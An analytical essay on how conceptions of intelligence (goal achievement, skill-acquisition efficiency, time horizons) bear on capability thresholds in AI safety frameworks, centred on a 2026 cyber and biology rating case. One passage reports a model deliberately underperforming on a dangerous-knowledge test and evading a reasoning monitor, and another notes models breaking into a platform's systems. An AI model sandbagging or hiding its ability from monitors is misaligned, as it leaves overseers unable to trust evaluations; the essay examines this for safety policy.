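# Which conception of intelligence should define dangerous capability thresholds for AI

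## What capability thresholds are and where a view of intelligence enters them

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI model's developer must add stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The thresholds mainly cover the risks of biological or chemical attacks, large cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up until people can no longer supervise it.

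A threshold for dangerous ability seems to need some idea of what ability is, and researchers disagree about that. The goal-achievement definition treats intelligence as success at reaching goals in many environments, by whatever means. Other researchers equate it with skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and prior knowledge a system needs to master a new task. Psychologists who test people usually work with a profile of distinct but correlated abilities, such as reasoning, memory and knowledge. A November 2026 proposal is to judge AI systems by how well they predict text. The same two models can rank differently under these conceptions, so the choice of conception could decide which model gets the stronger safeguards, depending on how developers build and apply their thresholds.

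### From threat model to safeguard

The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI begins with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each area of concern, it writes a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could contribute to such a harm. An area gets its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, the harm must be severe, and evaluations must be able to track the potential for it. The outcome must also have been impossible to bring about with the tools of about 2021, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently meet all five.

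OpenAI then sets two thresholds in each area. "High" marks a capability that significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model with that capability. "Critical" marks a capability that creates an unprecedented way of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

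No company can test the dangerous feat directly, since that would mean asking novices to make a pathogen. Developers instead use proxy evaluations, which are safe tests whose results stand in for the feat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives an example. OpenAI hypothesized that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge gained at the bench and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore gave Astra four sets of troubleshooting questions. The indicative threshold was the score of an 80th-percentile expert for three of the sets, and the score of the experts' most common answers for the tacit-knowledge set.

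| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published protocols with planted errors | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished protocols with planted errors | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four tests outright. It passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, reasoning that a model trained to decline dangerous questions may know the answers. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and added that the conclusion might still change after laboratory studies of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already have. The caution is reasonable because the conclusion requires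 inferring laboratory skill from answers on a written test, a novice's success from the model's skill, and a greater likelihood of attack from that success.

The inference to the Critical threshold is even longer. In one of the tests OpenAI uses for that threshold, a model has to predict how single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect the protein's function. The test uses unpublished laboratory data. Astra's predictions explained at most 40% of the variation (an R² of 0.40), below the indicative threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose 0.60 through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says such figures are difficult to set.

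### The wording in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 2 April 2026. Anthropic's revision log (2026) lists two later versions. The second, version 3.3, took effect on 26 May and rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Apart from minor changes in terminology, the log lists no changes to the thresholds for known weapons or AI research after version 3.1.

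OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its framework to suit more capable models. Two weeks later it still applied the April 2025 criteria to Astra. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was working at the end of September on a framework for the safety documentation that should precede large training runs. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 wording appears to stand.

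| Area | Developer and threshold | What the AI system must be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons of catastrophic potential | Filters on use, access controls and security at least as strong as today's |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
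| Cybersecurity | OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", unaided; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal" | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| AI research | Anthropic, automated R&D | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost; or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
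| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist; or deliver a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattack. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines them in the same way in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the levels for biological weapons and for cyberattack if it helps attackers enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. For AI research, one level is defined by progress well above the historical pace, and another by full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI.

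The three companies differ in how closely they tie thresholds to tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

None of these thresholds defines intelligence. Each describes a task in a particular domain, usually names the type of person the system would help or replace, and often includes a baseline for comparison. A model could meet the biological thresholds by reasoning from first principles or by recalling memorised material, and the wording does not distinguish between the two. The wording also does not specify how much of the task the model must do by itself, although OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity,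 in the 2025 text, does apply to a "tool-augmented" model.

General ability does appear in places. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", which resembles the goal-achievement definition. OpenAI lists a similar ability, carrying out a long sequence of actions without human direction, separately as a subject for research. It sets no threshold for this ability because, it says, the abilities on that list either need more study or do not directly cause severe harm.

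### Risk thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a statement about what a model can do. A risk threshold limits the harm, for example by allowing at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a system causes a thousand deaths. Applying such a limit requires estimating how many people would attempt the harm, how much the model would help them and how often the safeguards would stop them. Two companies could have identical models and only one exceed the limit, because the other guards its model better. Regulators in older industries can base these estimates on accident records, but AI developers have almost none for the catastrophes that worry them most. Capability thresholds serve as a substitute because a developer can at least test what the model does.

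The frameworks state their risk limits in words rather than numbers. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Until version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment, arguing that total risk depends on every developer and that if one company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace of development.

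Compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, are cruder and much easier to apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed by default as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, with little room for dispute, but it is only loosely connected to ability. Anthropic illustrates its AI-research threshold with a year in which developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective scale grows ninefold (or 81-fold at double the rate of progress). A count of operations would include only the threefold increase in computation. OpenAI similarly noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

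### How Astra came to be Critical

OpenAI applied its highest threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

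The weaker evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that memorization had raised the score, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

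The expert-led trials are more directly relevant to the wording. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel through its standard harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and turns to act), with up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In a hardened configuration of the kernel, it found previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

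It is debatable whether trials on one browser and one kernel cover "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including some that required finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A stricter reading of "many" and "hardened" could have kept the model at High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems right because every published figure is a lower bound on what a model can do with better elicitation (the effort to get its best performance in a test). OpenAI was judging whether the model could perform a specific feat, and it used no measure of general intelligence.

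The consequences were milder than the framework's wording suggests. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development if a model is Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August and some Astra work for longer, but it continued work that met its new controls, which the company itself judged good enough. It also paused some training for two weeks, but that was because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

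### Three places where a conception of intelligence can enter

A view of intelligence could most obviously enter in the threshold itself. A developer could replace a described feat with a level of general ability and require safeguards for any model above it. Astra's ratings make this difficult because OpenAI placed the model at Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and a single general score would have had to stand for all three. Ratings in these areas also change separately over time. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, though the two share their ratings for cybersecurity and biology.

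AI research is the exception, because its threshold already includes a general measure. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if AI contributions plausibly double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". To apply that test, someone must add up capabilities across tasks and decide what counts as a unit of progress. Anthropic's policy gives no formula for the sum, and different conceptions of intelligence would supply different formulas.

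A conception of intelligence can also affect what counts as evidence, even when the threshold is a specific feat. In one test on ExploitBench that Astra passed, OpenAI gave the model the description and patch of one flaw, and it failed to build a working attack from them. The model then recalled a different published flaw, built an attack from that and took control of the program. Under the goal-achievement definition, this is a resourceful success. Someone who measures skill-acquisition efficiency would discount it, because the decisive step came from memory. OpenAI's threshold concerns unknown flaws, so the episode is little evidence that Astra meets it, although an attacker could use such an attack against an unpatched machine.

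The biological proxies also depend on a conception of intelligence, though less explicitly. OpenAI uses the SHP2 test because some of the altered proteins behave in surprising ways that should take "advanced biological understanding to intuit". This is a claim about a construct, the attribute behind a test score. It assumes that one underlying ability produces both good predictions about a harmless protein and good designs for a dangerous agent. If the two tasks require separate skills, a low score on the prediction test is only weak evidence that a model can't design a dangerous agent.

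The remaining place where a view of intelligence enters is earlier, in deciding which models need close attention. Full testing for dangerous feats takes experts, laboratories and time, so developers want an easier way to tell when to begin. They already use rough measures of general ability for similar purposes. In August OpenAI required its new monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Anthropic committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models. Both rules compare models with an existing one but don't define what makes one model more capable than another. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would need the same definition.

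### Missed dangers and false alarms

A threshold can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by imposing safeguards on a model that did not need them. The worst dangers it could miss are enormous. For its Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI has in mind a new biological agent that could kill millions of people and against which society would have few defences. Such harms may also be irreversible, which is one reason OpenAI tracks areas such as biology.

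False alarms do less harm per case, but they are frequent and affect people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. That restriction also had a safety downside, because it delayed some of the people who find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

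Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *M* the net loss from missing it and *F* the loss from needless safeguards. Safeguards are worth having when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times *F*, any probability above 1% is enough. Nobody knows *M* or *F* precisely, but the rule explains why developers act before they have proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model had not crossed a threshold for AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

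If a model hid its ability, tests would be more likely to miss dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning missed about nine in ten of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to hide its ability. This weakens any threshold that depends on test scores, whatever conception of intelligence the tests use.

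The balance between the errors also depends on the stage at which a measure is used. An over-sensitive signal for testing takes up some evaluators' time, but an over-sensitive Critical threshold may mean the developer has to stop building the model. Missing a dangerous model is worst at the start, because a model that is never sent for testing goes through no later step that could reveal the danger. A rough measure of general ability could therefore be good enough to decide which models to test but much too rough to decide which ones to hold back.

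## Intelligence as achieving goals

The goal-achievement definition has an exact formula, so we can work out what would happen if a developer used it to set a capability threshold. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this as a formula.

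### The formula

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program or a language model with tools. An environment is whatever the agent acts on. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. This sounds narrow, but whoever designs the environment decides what earns the reward, so almost any task with a measurable outcome fits. Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as:

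Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score, π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far, and μ is an environment. Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

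Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight and a finite total. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weights are meant to reward agents that also prefer simple explanations.

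### What the weights do to a dangerous task

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Second | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Third | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
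| Total | | | | | 0.241 | 0.216 |

Agent A gets the higher score, although only B can do the third task. Suppose the third task is dangerous, such as breaking into a hardened server, and the other two are simple games. A threshold of 0.23 would require safeguards for A but not for B, even though only B can do the harm. Moving the threshold does not help, because any value low enough to include B also includes A. B would have to master about 26,000 more tasks as complex as the third to match A's score.

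The problem is worse for realistic tasks. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, whereas a program that simulates a modern browser would probably be millions of bits long, so successfully attacking that browser would add practically nothing to a model's score.

Legg and Hutter see this consequence as a merit. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, so it scores very low on their measure, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. That ranking is sensible for general intelligence but a poor guide to danger, since one narrow skill can be enough for a catastrophe.

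The measure is more informative when scores are high. An agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Such an agent would probably be dangerous in some domain, so a high score would be a good reason to add safeguards, though a low score wouldn't justify omitting them.

### Computing the score and choosing the machine

Nobody can compute Υ, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is a definition, and that a test only has to approximate it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, but they can't check for every possible pattern, so they run many statistical tests. A tester could similarly generate programs at random, run the agent in each one and weight the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence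 Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness developed a practical test of this kind and tried it on simple learning algorithms.

This is a fair defense of the definition, but an approximation keeps the same weights. If a tester draws programs in proportion to their weight, any particular 20-bit task comes up about once in a million draws, so the test would almost never include the task that matters.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so an 18-bit change can multiply an environment's weight by 262,144. If a different machine swapped the complexities of the first and third environments in the example, B's score would rise to about 0.266 and A's would fall to about 0.016.

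*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any rule of behavior a computer could follow, even "do nothing", some choice of reference machine gives that rule a score as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If the reference machine gives this environment a very short description, the environment gets most of the weight in the score, so keeping to the rule is almost the best thing an agent can do. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, can similarly score near zero under a different reference machine, while other agents score near one.

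One reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter also expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But no one has found a satisfactory test of whether a machine is natural. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

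Anyone who used the measure to regulate AI would therefore be choosing the weights, and could choose others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the idea of intelligence as good decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A regulator could likewise keep the idea but give the most weight to the environments where success would do the most harm.

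### Assistants with no goals of their own

Legg and Hutter write that if an agent had no objective, its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence", but this does not hold for misuse, where the user supplies the goal. A chatbot that never acts on its own can still explain to a novice why an experiment failed. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about this kind of help.

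There is a partial answer within the theory. The goal is part of the environment, so a tester can treat each question as an environment, reward correct answers, and give a score to a chatbot that wants nothing. But that score measures how well the chatbot answers questions. Uplift is a difference between two results for a person:

uplift = V(person with the model) − V(same person with existing tools)

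A model's own success rate does not determine how much it raises a person's chance of success. A model that can't physically do laboratory work may still double a novice's chance of succeeding at it. Another model may do a task perfectly but be no help to an expert who would have succeeded anyway.

Researchers can measure such differences directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so in a pilot reported in its paper *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had to shorten the running time of a script that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Neither model's solo score could have supplied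 this figure, but it comes from a single task and compares work with two different models, not work with and without AI.

### Levels of AGI and economic definitions

In practice, people who define intelligence by achievement use tasks that humans do instead of the infinite sum, and human performance instead of bits of complexity. The best-known scheme is "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published in 2023. It is a grid that rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. Performance runs from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least the level of the median skilled adult, to "Superhuman". Breadth is either narrow or general.

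The grid keeps information that Υ loses, such as Deep Blue's rank near the top of the narrow column. For general systems, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that DeepMind placed frontier language models at "Emerging AGI" and that DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

A threshold in the general column would have the same flaw as the three-environment example. A system reaches "Competent AGI" only when it is competent at most things, and it could be an expert at attacking computers long before that. A threshold in the narrow column would avoid this flaw, but someone would have to specify which narrow skills are dangerous, as developers already do when they write threat models.

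OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work". In effect, this weights tasks by what people will pay for them. That works fairly well for AI research, where the feared capability is the ability to do a highly paid job, but badly for biological weapons, because making pathogens is not a significant part of the economy.

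The September 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra show how hard such a definition is to apply. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model's release as the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman was also giving a personal opinion, which is weaker than a finding by OpenAI that Astra meets the charter's definition.

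The evidence is mixed. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is only one employer, but the result makes it harder to argue that Astra, an earlier model, already outperforms people at most paid work.

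Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to reach a similar verdict on a simplified version of the AGI claim, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under economic definitions it remained undecided, because there was no evidence about how much labor the systems could replace. Aguilera Briones also warned that a company with a financial interest in the verdict is a poor choice to write the definition.

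Neither OpenAI's safeguards nor any of its ratings of Astra depended on whether the model counted as AGI.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most useful of these practical measures, because it expresses achievement in a unit that people understand. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

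P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 10% of the time on tasks nine times as long.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

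A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a human, not how long the model works unattended. METR compares its human test subjects to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and people who do know it would be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

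A developer could still write a threshold in these terms, for example by requiring stronger safeguards above a horizon of 40 hours, but measurement error would be a serious problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as roughly 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were that long at the time, and METR had only estimates of how long many of the longest tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

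At the November pace of progress, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months. A developer that fixed a threshold at 40 hours might act four months too early or too late. That error is tolerable if the threshold is used to decide when to begin testing, but not if it is used to make the final decision on release.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the units of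 every measure of AI capability vary in size, unlike degrees Celsius.

Unequal steps on a scale matter little for a fixed cutoff, which only requires models to be in the right order. But Anthropic's threshold for AI research also covers a doubling in the rate of progress, which can't be measured without units of constant size. Anthropic could use time horizons to rank models, but time horizons alone could not establish whether AI is now improving twice as fast.

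METR also needs tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, and its earlier work found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is part of a research scientist's job, so a horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks overstates how close a model is to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may not last.

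For cyberattacks, a 50% horizon may instead understate what a model can do, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success in twenty attempts. But repetition doesn't help with every task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks lasting roughly two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts would help only with the mixed group. Attackers can also divide some kinds of work. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many copies of a model could do them in parallel. Searching a large body of code for flaws can often be divided this way, so a model with a short horizon could do much of it.

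### Are domain thresholds a special case?

Someone who favors the goal-achievement definition could argue that safety frameworks already use it. On this view, a capability threshold takes the general definition, discards the harmless goals and keeps the dangerous ones. The formula allows this. Let D be a set of dangerous environments, and give each one a weight *w* that reflects how bad success would be:

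Υ_D(π) = Σ *w*(μ) V(π, μ), adding up only over environments in D

If D contains only the third environment, B gets the maximum score and A gets zero, which is the right order. Much of the frameworks' language also fits this conception. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and Anthropic's threshold for AI research both describe success at a goal without specifying how to achieve it.

Legg and Hutter are just as indifferent to how a system achieves its goals. When critics raised the case of a machine that looks up every answer in a gigantic table prepared in advance, Legg and Hutter replied that its method would not matter to them if it really could solve a huge range of problems. This is the right attitude for someone worried about an attack, since an attack that follows a copied recipe does as much damage as one that follows an original recipe. François Chollet, an AI researcher,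 objects to this indifference because developers can improve performance by adding training data, so success at a task need not reveal much intelligence.

The argument fits less well for thresholds on help to novices, which concern the difference in a person's success with and without the model. One could treat the person and the model together as the agent, but the relevant measure would then be the gap between that agent's score and the person's score without the model. This gap would vary with the person's skill and the tools already available.

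Adding up the scores would also be a mistake, because weakness in one area can offset strength in another. A model that was excellent at cyberattacks and useless in biology might stay below the threshold. Developers instead require safeguards if a model crosses the threshold in any one area, which means acting when V(π, μ) exceeds a set level for at least one environment in D.

Restricting the definition to dangerous goals also removes most of what made it a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter required a wide range of environments because a very limited machine can succeed at a single task. Deep Blue, for example, would pass if D contained only chess. A threshold restricted to dangerous goals measures performance at those goals, and an evaluator learns nothing more about the danger by calling that performance intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*,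 follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in holding that a definition of this kind should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, not as right or wrong. For triggering safeguards, the useful part of the goal-achievement definition is its focus on results, and the threat model has to supply the goals.

Testing across a wide range of environments is still useful for finding dangers that nobody has listed. D contains only the harms that a developer has thought of, and a model that can pursue long, unfamiliar projects might cause others. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage partly addresses this because it describes a general capacity to act autonomously rather than a particular attack. Time horizons on a broad set of tasks are reasonable evidence of that capacity, and a sharp rise in them would be a good reason to look for dangers missing from D.

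## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to judging systems by performance alone and proposes an alternative definition of intelligence. He describes two ways to raise a system's skill without making it better at learning. A developer can build in prior knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or keep adding training data. In the extreme case, a program stores an enormous number of situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well, but it would be useless for anything its stored situations didn't cover.

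Chollet's example of skill gained through large amounts of data is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It had 45,000 years' worth of practice and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet thinks people overrate such systems because we can infer intelligence from skill in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same skill by a shortcut that doesn't help with anything else. The biological tests in safety frameworks raise a similar doubt. A person who can say why a virology experiment failed has usually spent years in a laboratory, whereas a model may have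 read about the same mistake.

### The definition, part by part

In plain words, Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a learner converts priors and experience into new skills, counting only worthwhile tasks that hold some surprises. Priors are whatever the system knows before it starts to learn the task. The formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The average covers the scope, the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems. Chollet requires a scope because no learner is good at everything. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the person making the comparison places on solving it.

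C is a curriculum, meaning one sequence of training situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system to the required skill level, so a system that learns a task half the time gets about half the credit.

The remaining terms are fractions of a program's length. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length in bits, the Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter write as K. "H(S given X)" is the number of bits needed to produce S from X.

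| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | [H(S) − H(S given the starting system)] / H(S) | How much of the solution the system contains before training |
| Experience, E | Sum over training steps of [H(S given the system) − H(S given the system and the new data)] / H(S) | How much relevant, new information the training supplies |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | H(S given the starting system and the training solution) / H(S) | How much of the solution is still missing after training |

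The "training solution" is the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. If it also passes the final test, the task has no generalization difficulty and contributes nothing to the score. (Chollet's text at one point calls GD the share that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.)

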